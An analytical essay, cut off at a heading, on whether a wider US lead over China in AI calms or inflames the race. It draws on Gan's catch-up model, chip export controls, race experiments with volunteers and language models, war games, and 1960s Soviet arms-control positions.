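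Both sides face this problem, but the weaker one may depend more on secrecy. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would have photographed each other's territory from the air. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the country was. Equal access would have given the Americans far more useful information than it gave the Soviets.

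Exposure could also weaken a laggard's bargaining position. In Stafford and Trager's example, the leader shares technology with a laggard that is two discoveries behind but not with one that is three behind. Their basic model assumes that both sides know the gap. If the leader didn't, a laggard three discoveries behind would want to appear closer, and an inspection could end the deal by revealing the actual gap.

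For AI, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Plan A estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of them, but this would also give each country a fairly complete list of targets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research and policy work done now could reduce both the costs and the security concerns of verification.

Chip controls can also make it harder for the laggard to show that it is complying with an agreement. Kokotajlo points out that if Chinese companies smuggle chips, the Chinese government may not know where they all are. It might then be unable to prove that it has no secret project, even if it sincerely wants a deal. He therefore favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

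## Whether widening the lead calms the race

Plan A asks the United States to give up part of its lead in exchange for an agreement. Anthropic argues for nearly the reverse, which is to widen the lead first and use it to slow down safely. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A leader that is many months ahead can spend some of those months on safety and still finish first.
2. A laggard with little hope of winning has less reason to race and more reason to negotiate.
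3. The leader can therefore accept restraint, alone or in an agreement, without losing.

The usual proposals for widening the lead are to deny the laggard chips and stop it from copying the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that no country should race to build AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. On its definition, a country that races refuses to slow itself down and tries to slow its rivals. Widening the lead for the sake of safety is not quite the same, because its supporters want to slow rivals but also mean to slow down at home. Critics doubt that the leader would ever slow down.

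### From Aschenbrenner to Amodei

In a 2024 passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. He also thought a close race would make arms control unstable, which suggests a wide lead would make arms control easier to maintain.

Anthropic has applied this reasoning to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, said that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In January 2026, the US government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Amodei called this "crazy" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He also told Axios that America was years ahead in chips and that cutting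 off China's supply "gives us the time" to deal with AI's dangers (Mishra, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Chips To China Is Like Selling Nukes*, 2026).

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked Washington to withhold chipmaking equipment as well as chips. He also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, Stan reports. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises the reasoning as being that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed more. Amodei still supported export controls in November.

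Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to lock in would cover about that much time, but the present lead probably wouldn't.

### How far ahead the United States is

Anthropic (2025) told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. Epoch AI put the average gap at seven months, and scaling01's backward-looking estimates for Kimi K3 were lower. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at "several months or more". These comparisons mostly cover released models, so a developer with a much better unreleased model could be further ahead than they show.

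The gap in computing power is much larger. Parrack estimated it at about nine to one. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic's policy paper cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, reaches only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Parrack's estimate and the Huawei figures measure different things, since Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips.

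Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, despite the large gap in computing power. The Decoder reports that Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies smuggling chips, renting American computing power in foreign data centres, and systematically *distilling* American models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these data centres. That would be a much bigger effect than a few per cent off a benchmark score, but the forecast assumes a complete cut-off, and Chinese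 companies could still obtain smuggled chips.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI companies narrow the gap with American ones. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". Reuters later quoted an American official who saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. The answer affects how long a leader could stop without losing its lead.

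### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, in addition to the progress the laggard makes through its own research.

Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead and both sides gain 1 point a month. The laggard gets 0.8 of its point from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader halts, the laggard slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. It takes about 12 months to catch up, compared with six at its original speed. After six months it is still 1.9 points behind and gaining less than half a point a month. A leader can therefore halt for longer than its lead in months without being caught, and the difference is greatest when the laggard depends heavily on copying.

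Gan's full model also gives 12 months with a diffusion share of 81%. It includes AI speeding up AI research and computing power doubling every six months. The 4.4-month figure is for a laggard that has the leader's computing power and copies nothing. It is shorter than the six-month lag because the laggard would start with twice the computing power that the leader had at the same stage.

These inputs are scenario assumptions. The AI Futures Project proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months, and Gan calculated the diffusion share that would make the two consistent. In the simpler version of the model, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. The 81% is therefore derived from assumptions rather than measured from how much China copies, and the model provides no evidence for the 12-month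 catch-up time because Gan used it as an input.

The example also assumes that the laggard can do very little research by itself, only as much as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. Parrack's nine-to-one ratio would give China about 11% of the leader's computing power. With that share and the same rate of diffusion, the paper's equations give a catch-up time of about seven and a half months.

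### What chip controls and better security would add

Gan then asks what would happen if policy weakened the laggard. He models restrictions on hardware as slower research, and better protection of algorithms as slower diffusion. The table shows the chance of a global catastrophe if the leader pauses to do safety research, either for 12 months or for as long as it can without losing its lead.

| Change to the laggard | Catch-up time | Risk with a 12-month pause | Risk with the longest pause |
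|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Growth in research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Own research a quarter slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

Each measure adds one to three months. That is a small gain from halving diffusion, which would be hard to do, and Gan doesn't model what any of the measures would cost. But every row of the table starts with the same gap. Controls in force for years before the pause could also widen that gap, so the table may understate their effect.

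Halving diffusion lowers the risk by about 11 percentage points if the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, but by only about 4 if it still pauses for just 12 months. A leader that widens its lead and carries on as before gets at most the smaller reduction.

### Spending the lead on speed

In Gan's scenario, the risk is 80% if both sides race at full speed. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing power to safety. If the leader pauses for as long but uses all its computing power to serve customers, the risk is 71% and the laggard gets ahead. Extra months therefore reduce the risk much more if the leader uses them for safety rather than sales.

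A leader might also speed up to help safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge an argument that alignment research needs more capable models, both to study and to help with the work. On that view, a developer could use its whole lead to build stronger AI and justify this as preparation for safety research.

Amodei admits that a leading company accelerates the field, even though being ahead gives it more influence over its rivals' safety practices. His answer is that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If his account is right, a leader can choose to make such sacrifices, but the choice remains the company's own. A laggard has no reason to feel reassured by a pause that may never happen, so the argument that a wider lead calms the race needs something firmer, such as a law or a commitment backed by inspections.

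### Several companies share the lead

Several companies share America's lead over China. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk after R1's release, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could make models at or near the frontier, and one Chinese company. By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic had stopped for seven months because China was seven months behind, OpenAI would have passed it almost at once. Karpf describes the companies' race for market share and investors' cash as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

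The American companies could slow down together. Amodei proposes this, but notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. A common rule solves the problem of the company that gets left behind. It doesn't necessarily make the world safer, as Gan shows by testing several rules while a foreign laggard keeps racing:

| Rule for the leading country | Catastrophe from the leader's AI | Catastrophe from the laggard's AI | Total risk |
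|---|---|---|---|
| None, full-speed race | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 49% | 47% | 97% |
| Delay before new models help with research | 51% | 36% | 87% |
| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | 11% | 31% | 41% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% |

(The columns count whichever catastrophe comes first. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

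The ceiling slows development just enough to keep the monthly risk below a limit. The delay makes researchers use a model from some months earlier when they build the next one. Both rules look sensible if there is no foreign rival. Counting only the risk from the leader's AI, the ceiling cuts it from 75% to 65% and the delay cuts it to 68%.

When a laggard is racing, both rules backfire because of when they slow the leader down. The monthly risk is highest near the end, when AI is most capable, so the leader loses most of its time then. The laggard can then catch up, with a very powerful system but less safety knowledge. Two dangerous projects now run at once, and for longer because the leader takes longer to finish. Fixed shares of computing power do better because they spread the delay over the whole period.

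A leader doesn't have to move fast to stay in front. The laggard in this example does so little research of its own that the leader can keep its lead indefinitely by putting about 0.86% of its computing power into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But the 0.06% that Gan's three labs would choose together if they had no foreign rival is too little, and the laggard would overtake them after 13.6 months.

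Staying in front isn't enough for safety either. If the leader does just enough research to finish first and keeps its safety spending at the usual 5%, the total risk is 72%, most of it from the laggard. At that level of safety spending, the best fixed research share is 2.5%, which lowers the total risk to 57%. The leader needs to be careful, but also to limit how long the laggard runs at full speed.

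All these figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan gives the example of a leader using its AI to intervene against the other side's risk. If the laggard's project continues instead, a 12-month pause cuts the total risk only from 99% to 94%. The figure drops to 47% if the laggard also adopts half of the leader's progress in safety. In that case, sharing safety research reduces risk far more than finishing first does. Blocking all diffusion could hinder this sharing, although a leader could try to publish its safety methods while protecting the rest.

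### Whether a hopeless laggard gives up

In a patent race, a firm that falls far enough behind quits to save money, but a country that expects to lose its independence if its rival wins has more reason to keep going. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile laggard may gamble on an unsafe system. It could also try to set the leader back.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines this question using the assumptions of people who favour a race, which are that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. On these assumptions, a rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence, above all if superintelligence could destroy the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The rival would have reason to spy on the project or sabotage it, and might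 even attack data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.

They allow three exceptions in which a rival might not attack: the rival may not realise how important superintelligence is, the project may stay secret, or the rival may believe that it can still win. The last exception requires a close race, so widening the lead removes one of the few things that might hold a rival back. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that a laggard with no hope of winning calms down.

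Bauschard makes a similar point about Taiwan. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might move against the island, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development if it believed that American companies were close to human-level AI. A lead that Americans regard as a safety margin could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act.

A preventive war still seems unlikely in many circumstances. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might accept a similar risk if it could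 see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The laggard would then have the most reason to act when the leader's advantage was growing fastest.

Theft is less dramatic but probably more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Someone who favours a wider lead can reply that this is a reason for better security, and Gan's table partly supports that reply. But theft is a worse problem for a leader that pauses, because it has given up the chance to rebuild its advantage by moving further ahead.

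A leader may be able to stay ahead without provoking an attack. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a general technological advantage, which they think is compatible with restraint, from a project to build superintelligence. In their view, each side would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to. A leader could then keep its economy and ordinary AI ahead while proving that it had no superintelligence project. But the same chips could serve either purpose, so a laggard that sees only the chip controls can't tell which one the leader is pursuing.

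Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war is more plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. They also think that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If they are right, the effect of a lead depends heavily on what the leader says it is for. Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman quote, is hard to reconcile with saying that the lead is only meant to buy time for safety.

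### Whether controls help Chinese chipmakers

Chip companies have a more practical objection. *Davos 2026* (2026), from eWeek, describes the industry's argument that restrictions may delay China but also encourage Beijing to make its own chips. China may then replace Nvidia's chips with a supply that Washington can't cut off.

In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra replies that China's position should be compared with where it would be if it had the chips as well as its talent and energy. He thinks the race would be much tighter. This is a fair answer to anyone who cites good Chinese models as proof that controls have failed, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe the last few years without the controls. Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese labs partly to export controls and partly to limited capital.

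The forecast that Huawei's capacity will fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's suggests that Chinese chipmakers won't catch up by the end of 2027. It doesn't rule out the objection, because the objection is mostly about what happens after that. An advantage that lasts until 2028 might be enough for someone who expects superintelligence by then, but not worth its drawbacks to someone who expects it in the 2040s.

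Controls could also change how the laggard makes progress. Gan compares laggards that are all six months behind and moving at the same speed when the leader halts, but that rely on copying to different degrees:

| Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 6.0 months |

A crackdown on copying would gain the leader time if it slowed Chinese developers down. But if they replaced the copying with their own research and kept pace, the leader would lose time, and a government that watched only benchmarks would miss the change because the lead on every benchmark would still be six months.

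### Negotiating from further ahead

Anthropic also hopes that a wider lead would help in safety talks with Chinese experts. A lead makes it easier for the leader to police a pause, since a laggard that cheats needs longer to get in front. Gan calculates that for an agreement to be workable at the start, a laggard that copies nothing must be at least 11.6 months behind if it has as much computing power as the leader, 7.3 months if it has half as much and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. So chip controls can make up for a shorter lead in capability.

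The laggard also has to want the agreement. In Gan's main example, each side expects half the control over the future if the race resumes, and the agreement is workable for 18.9 months. If the leader expects 55%, the laggard gains less from complying and is more tempted to cheat, which shortens the workable period to 10.8 months. At 60%, it falls to 2.9 months.

A real increase in the lead would probably give the leader more time to catch a cheater and the laggard more reason to cheat. Gan varies these two effects separately, so the model doesn't show which would be stronger. Anthropic's argument assumes that the extra time matters more.

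## Experiments and war games on being ahead and behind

Whether a wider lead calms a race depends partly on how people behave when they are ahead or behind. In formal models, this behaviour follows from assumptions about what the players want. Researchers have also observed it directly by paying volunteers to race each other, running war games and having language models play.

### A race between volunteers

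The July 2026 paper *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an experiment that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed to resemble the AI race models. Between June 2024 and July 2025 they recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 finished. The average age was 28, and 44% were South African.

Each player took the role of a company and raced against one anonymous rival. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

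A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of a "setback" that wiped out all the money they had earned in the race. Choosing Unsafe in only half the rounds halved that chance. A setback did not harm the rival, and the loser of the race faced no risk of one.

Under the paper's formulas, two players who always choose Safe can expect to earn 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, they can expect 61 units each when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. Players in the 60% and 90% groups could therefore have expected to earn much more if both had always chosen Safe, but players in each of these groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

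The main preregistered test compared the 60% and 90% groups and showed no difference. Players' attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But 69% of that group was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference between the two groups' choices is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

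### How much being behind mattered

The findings about rivals and race position come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers turned to after the planned tests had found nothing.

The rival's last move had the larger effect. In a simple version of the analysis, a player who chooses Unsafe half the time after the rival plays Safe would choose it about 70% of the time after the rival plays Unsafe. Part of this difference may arise because both players in some pairs are reckless, which can look like copying. In the type of analysis registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, the effect is much smaller and just misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

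The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker and depends on what the two players did in the previous round. The table, calculated from the coefficients of the paper's fullest model, shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe change with each step a player is ahead.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −26% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −8% |
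| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +23% |

After a round in which both players chose Safe, players are more likely to choose Unsafe when behind than when ahead. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would do so about 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. This result is only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reverses. When the analysis ignores what both players did in the previous round and estimates one effect for everybody, players who are ahead are slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but that effect isn't significant.

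One reason the results are unclear is that all players started level, so they could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival. The leaders therefore included many people who already liked playing Unsafe, which could hide any tendency for a lead to make players more cautious. Giving randomly chosen players a head start of a few steps would separate the effect of being ahead from this existing preference.

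The rules also gave laggards a good reason to be reckless. A player who was sure to lose could earn an extra 1.4 units a round by choosing Unsafe, at no risk. For a player who was sure to win a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each Unsafe choice added 10 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 units. Players who cared only about money would have taken fewer risks when safely ahead, even if they had no fear of falling behind, so it is surprising that the effect of position is so weak.

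A laggard that caused an AI catastrophe would suffer more than the players did, and so would its rival. In that respect the experiment probably makes recklessness from behind more attractive than it is in reality. The £2 prize has the opposite effect, because defeat cost so little. Players also had two minutes for each decision and nobody to consult, whereas a board or a cabinet can take weeks and has members who may object. The experiment can show how ordinary people respond to a rival under rules that everyone knows, and they mostly responded to what the rival had just done.

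### Four simple strategies

To explain these choices, Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies, adapting earlier evolutionary models of AI races by Han and co-authors:

- *Always Safe* and *Always Unsafe* never change.
- *Conditionally Safe* starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move.
- *Conditionally Antisocial Safe* starts with Unsafe and then copies in the same way.

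The model calculates each strategy's average earnings against each of the others, then tracks a population of 100 players who tend to switch to strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. If players respond strongly to earnings, Always Unsafe prevails when the maximum risk is 10%, the copier that opens with Unsafe prevails at 60%, and the copier that opens with Safe prevails at 90%.

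Always Safe does badly throughout because a rival can choose Unsafe once, choose Safe from then on, and win by half a step at very little risk. At 90%, the copier that opens with Safe does well because it loses to a rival that always chooses Unsafe, and the loser never faces a setback. The copier falls half a step behind in the first round, stays there, and averages 16.6 units, while the winner averages only 11.8. If a setback hurt both players, as a serious AI accident might, staying behind would not protect the copier.

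If players respond strongly to earnings, the model predicts that almost everyone chooses Unsafe at 60% and Safe at 90%. But real players behaved alike in the two groups. In the best-fitting version, players therefore respond so weakly that someone comparing two strategies picks the one that earns 10 units more only 52.5% of the time. Players choosing among the four strategies at random would choose Unsafe half the time, which is close to what happened, so the good fit is weak evidence that people used these strategies. The model may help to explain why unsafe behaviour spreads between rivals, but it can't explain an effect of falling behind, because none of the four strategies depends on who is ahead.

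### Whether laggards in patent races give up

Experiments on patent races are a better test of position, because some of them assign who starts ahead and who starts behind. Kassab and Xie had 94 people in Montreal play ten two-player races each, against changing opponents, for a total of 470 races. Some races started level and others started with one player two or four points ahead. Each player started both ahead and behind at each of these gaps. The first to reach 16 points won a prize worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could do nothing, buy one point, or buy two points at four times the price of one. If both players bought something, each also got a free point, to represent knowledge leaking between firms.

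Players who were level invested the most. In the longer races they bought an average of 1.65 points a round, compared with 1.47 for leaders and 0.84 for laggards. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

In theory, a laggard two or more points behind should quit at once, and the leader should then coast along at one point a round. What the players did depended much more on the size of the gap:

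| Gap | Laggard buys nothing | Laggard buys two points | Leader buys two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 points | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 points | 53% | 31% | 51% |

Laggards bought nothing 65% of the time when they were five points behind, and 92% of the time when they were six points behind, a gap of more than a third of the whole race. At smaller gaps, both laggards and leaders often kept buying. In the longer races, pairs that started two points apart wasted 20% of what they could have earned together, although in theory they should have wasted nothing. Pairs that started level wasted 27%. A lead did reduce racing, but a modest lead reduced it much less than the theory predicts.

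With practice, players behaved more as the theory predicts. In sessions that began with short races and ended with long ones, laggards cut their average purchase from 0.97 points a round to 0.59. When the order was reversed, the average fell from 1.10 to 0.95. Companies and states won't get ten practice races, so laggards' early play, when they bought more, may better indicate how they would behave.

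Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002) gives the theory less support. It tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which progress depends partly on luck. Level players invested more as they neared the finish, but this may just reflect a general tendency to invest more after making progress. Leaders invested more than laggards only when the laggards were far behind. The theory also predicts that a widening gap will leave the leader to race alone, but this didn't happen. Luck may partly explain why the two experiments' results differ. In Kassab and Xie's race, players are certain to gain the points they buy, so a laggard can see exactly when its position is hopeless.

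According to Kassab and Xie's review, Aghion and colleagues (2018) found that stiffer competition in the product market made firms that were level invest more and firms that were behind invest less, which fits the theory. Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) studied races with a series of prizes and no finish line, and found that players responded less to costs and prizes than the theory predicts.

An experiment by Silipo (2005), also described in that review, is closer to restraint because the players could choose to do research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This suggests that parity helps rivals reach an agreement but does not necessarily make it last. However, the players were agreeing to share research rather than to slow down.

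Laggards in patent-race experiments spend less as the gap grows, while some laggards in Domingos and Han's AI race experiment took more risks. As in the formal models, these results are compatible. Quitting a patent race saves money, but players in the AI race could not quit, and the unsafe option paid more. A real AI developer that falls behind can quit or take more risks, and no experiment described here gives players both options.

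### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play Domingos and Han's race and compared the results with the human data. (Han is a co-author of both papers.) In the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average at 54%.

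Players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues grouped the players by their sequences of moves and positions and found 11 common patterns. Humans showed all 11, while almost all of the two Claude models' play fell into two. The best predictor of a player's move was the rival's last move for humans and Claude Sonnet 5, but the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano.

They also ran races with three to five players, including 180 in which the models got no instructions about character. GPT-5-nano then took more risks when it was behind. When a prompt gave it a cautious or risk-taking character, the pattern changed:

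| Character given to GPT-5-nano | Unsafe when leading | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Risk-taking | 63% | 54% | 50% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time wherever it stood.

Much of the apparent reversal, in which being behind makes cautious players reckless and reckless players cautious, could come from how the researchers defined a leader. They counted everyone tied for first place as one. If all the players choose Safe, they stay tied, so the data contain many leaders who choose Safe, and if they all choose Unsafe, the data contain many leaders who choose Unsafe. This could happen even if no model paid any attention to its position.

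It's also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. In another test, they replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the game in several stories. The story affected the model's choices only when P meant Safe. A stronger model might do much better, but these results are weak evidence of how a person, a company or a government would act. They would matter more directly if companies let such models make decisions about development.

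### Intelligence Rising

War games include options that the online race lacks, such as attacking a rival or signing an agreement and then breaking it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played over four years, in which teams act out possible futures for AI.

No team delayed deploying its AI because of safety concerns, which counts against the hope that a leader will use its lead to improve safety. Teams in second place attacked the leader, which fits Katzke and Futerman's warning that a laggard may try to sabotage a rival that is pulling ahead. Teams also often broke agreements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves stress that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks.

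This evidence comes from the reflections of three facilitators, so it can't show how often teams with a large lead behaved differently from teams with a small one. Nobody assigned leads at random. The people who design a war game also decide how dangerous the technology is and how well an attack works, and if they make attacks carry little risk, laggards will attack. Players can also be bolder than a government because a team that attacks the leader doesn't have to live with the retaliation after the game ends.

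## Soviet demands for parity in the strategic arms talks

The Soviet Union rejected a freeze on strategic nuclear weapons in 1964, when it was far behind the United States, and accepted one in 1972, after it had caught up. This is the best-known evidence that a laggard accepts limits only near *parity*, or rough equality between the two sides' forces. Unlike players in a war game, both governments faced real consequences from what they agreed to.

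The Americans defined strategic forces as the missiles and bombers that could reach one superpower's homeland from the other's. These included land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles, and heavy bombers. The table counts launchers and bombers, not warheads. The 1972 totals come from *SALT II*, a chapter of an official U.S. Department of Defense history, and the 1979 totals come from data the two governments exchanged. The other figures are rounded Western estimates.

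| Date | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet total as share of American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1964, freeze proposal | 830 ICBMs, 420 submarine missiles, 630 bombers: 1,880 | 200, 120 and 190: 510 | 27% |
| Mid-1967, Glassboro meeting | 1,050, 660 and 600: 2,310 | 500, 130 and 200: 830 | 36% |
| Late 1969, talks begin | 1,050, 660 and 550: 2,260 | 1,100, 200 and 150: 1,450 | 64% |
| Late 1972, after the first agreements | 2,200 | 2,500 | 114% |
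| 1974, Vladivostok meeting | 1,050, 660 and 440: 2,150 | 1,580, 720 and 140: 2,440 | 113% |
| June 1979, second treaty | 1,054, 656 and 573: 2,283 | 1,398, 950 and 156: 2,504 | 110% |

### A freeze offered from far ahead

In *Radio and Television Remarks on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* on 21 January 1964, Johnson (1964) asked both sides to explore a freeze on the numbers and kinds of their strategic missiles and aircraft, both offensive and defensive. American officials then argued about the details for months. A declassified history of the Johnson years by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025) describes these arguments and the Soviet response.

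Soviet negotiators objected that the freeze would allow a planned NATO nuclear force, which they feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. They also questioned why the freeze left out shorter-range missiles. When the Americans explained in August how they wanted to verify the freeze, the Soviets called the inspections excessive. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet ambassador at the talks, hinted privately that something might be possible if the Americans dropped their inspection demands, but he made no counterproposal. A British minister had already told the UK Parliament (1964) in July that the Russians still would not accept the plan.

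The agency concluded that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority. This was an American reading of Soviet motives, but the missile counts make it plausible. By 1972 the United States had added about 460 missiles to its 1964 total, while the Soviet Union had added roughly 2,000. A freeze in 1964 would have prevented the larger Soviet build-up and left the Soviet Union with a force about a quarter the size of the American one.

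The Americans also had a plan to cut strategic forces by equal percentages as part of general disarmament. A 30% cut from the 1964 totals would have removed about 560 American launchers and bombers but only 150 Soviet ones. The American advantage in absolute numbers would have shrunk, but the Soviet Union would still have had only 27% as many as the United States. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that such cuts would favour the United States.

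The arms control agency thought the Soviets were unlikely to accept percentage cuts, partly because they would have to declare their forces first and so formally admit their inferiority. In 1965 it proposed that the United States remove about 700 aircraft and missile launchers in return for commensurate Soviet reductions, without opening declarations. The Joint Chiefs replied that the Soviets could meet a quota of 700 with short-range and obsolete weapons while the United States scrapped half of its Minuteman force, its main ICBMs. The administration shelved the idea.

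The Soviet Union's own proposal, known as the "nuclear umbrella", was for each side to destroy almost all its nuclear missiles and bombers in the first stage of disarmament and keep only a small number of missiles, perhaps fewer than 100, until the end. This would have set an equal ceiling far below both sides' forces. In 1964 the Soviet Union, as the laggard, would not accept unequal limits, and the United States, as the leader, rejected equal ones, objecting that the Soviet plan would give up American nuclear superiority and foreign bases before there was any international force to keep the peace.

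Tsarapkin attacked the American position at the committee's last meeting of the year. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1964), he complained that Western proposals offered control without disarmament, and that gradual percentage cuts would leave both sides able to wage nuclear war throughout. He didn't mention the freeze by name. He also said that a certain balance of military strength already existed, although the Soviet Union was far behind in strategic forces. A laggard that wants to be treated as an equal has an obvious reason not to cite its own weakness when it rejects a freeze.

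Johnson proposed that both countries stop producing nuclear material for weapons. The Joint Chiefs warned that the American lead in such material would narrow after 1965, and that a ban might later stop benefiting the United States. A leader that expects its lead to shrink gains more from a freeze now than from one in five years, and its rival can work this out too.

### A CIA analyst's case for Soviet restraint

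In *The Soviet Strategic Interest in Limited Disarmament* (March 1964), the CIA analyst Irwin Halpern argued that Moscow might want limits precisely because it was behind, rather than hold out for equality. The Soviets probably hoped at least to stop the gap from widening, and at most to tip the balance in their favour. Even equal cuts would help them by taking away the United States' greater capacity to build more weapons, an advantage that didn't appear in the force totals.

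Halpern thought that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had clearly rejected a crash programme to build strategic weapons. Instead, Khrushchev tried cheaper ways to compete, such as exaggerating Soviet missile strength and, in 1962, secretly placing missiles in Cuba. In Halpern's view, American superiority helped to provoke the Cuban gamble, then forced Khrushchev to retreat once the danger became clear. Here a laggard did take a large risk to close a gap, although Halpern believed the Soviets had badly underestimated that risk.

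The prediction about limits did not come true in the 1960s. Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, and his successors built the missiles he had supposedly decided against. Halpern called the study a working paper and warned that Soviet policy was still unsettled and that some military leaders opposed arms control. The same weakness could apparently justify either limits or a build-up, depending on who led the country.

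### The Soviet build-up and the Glassboro meeting

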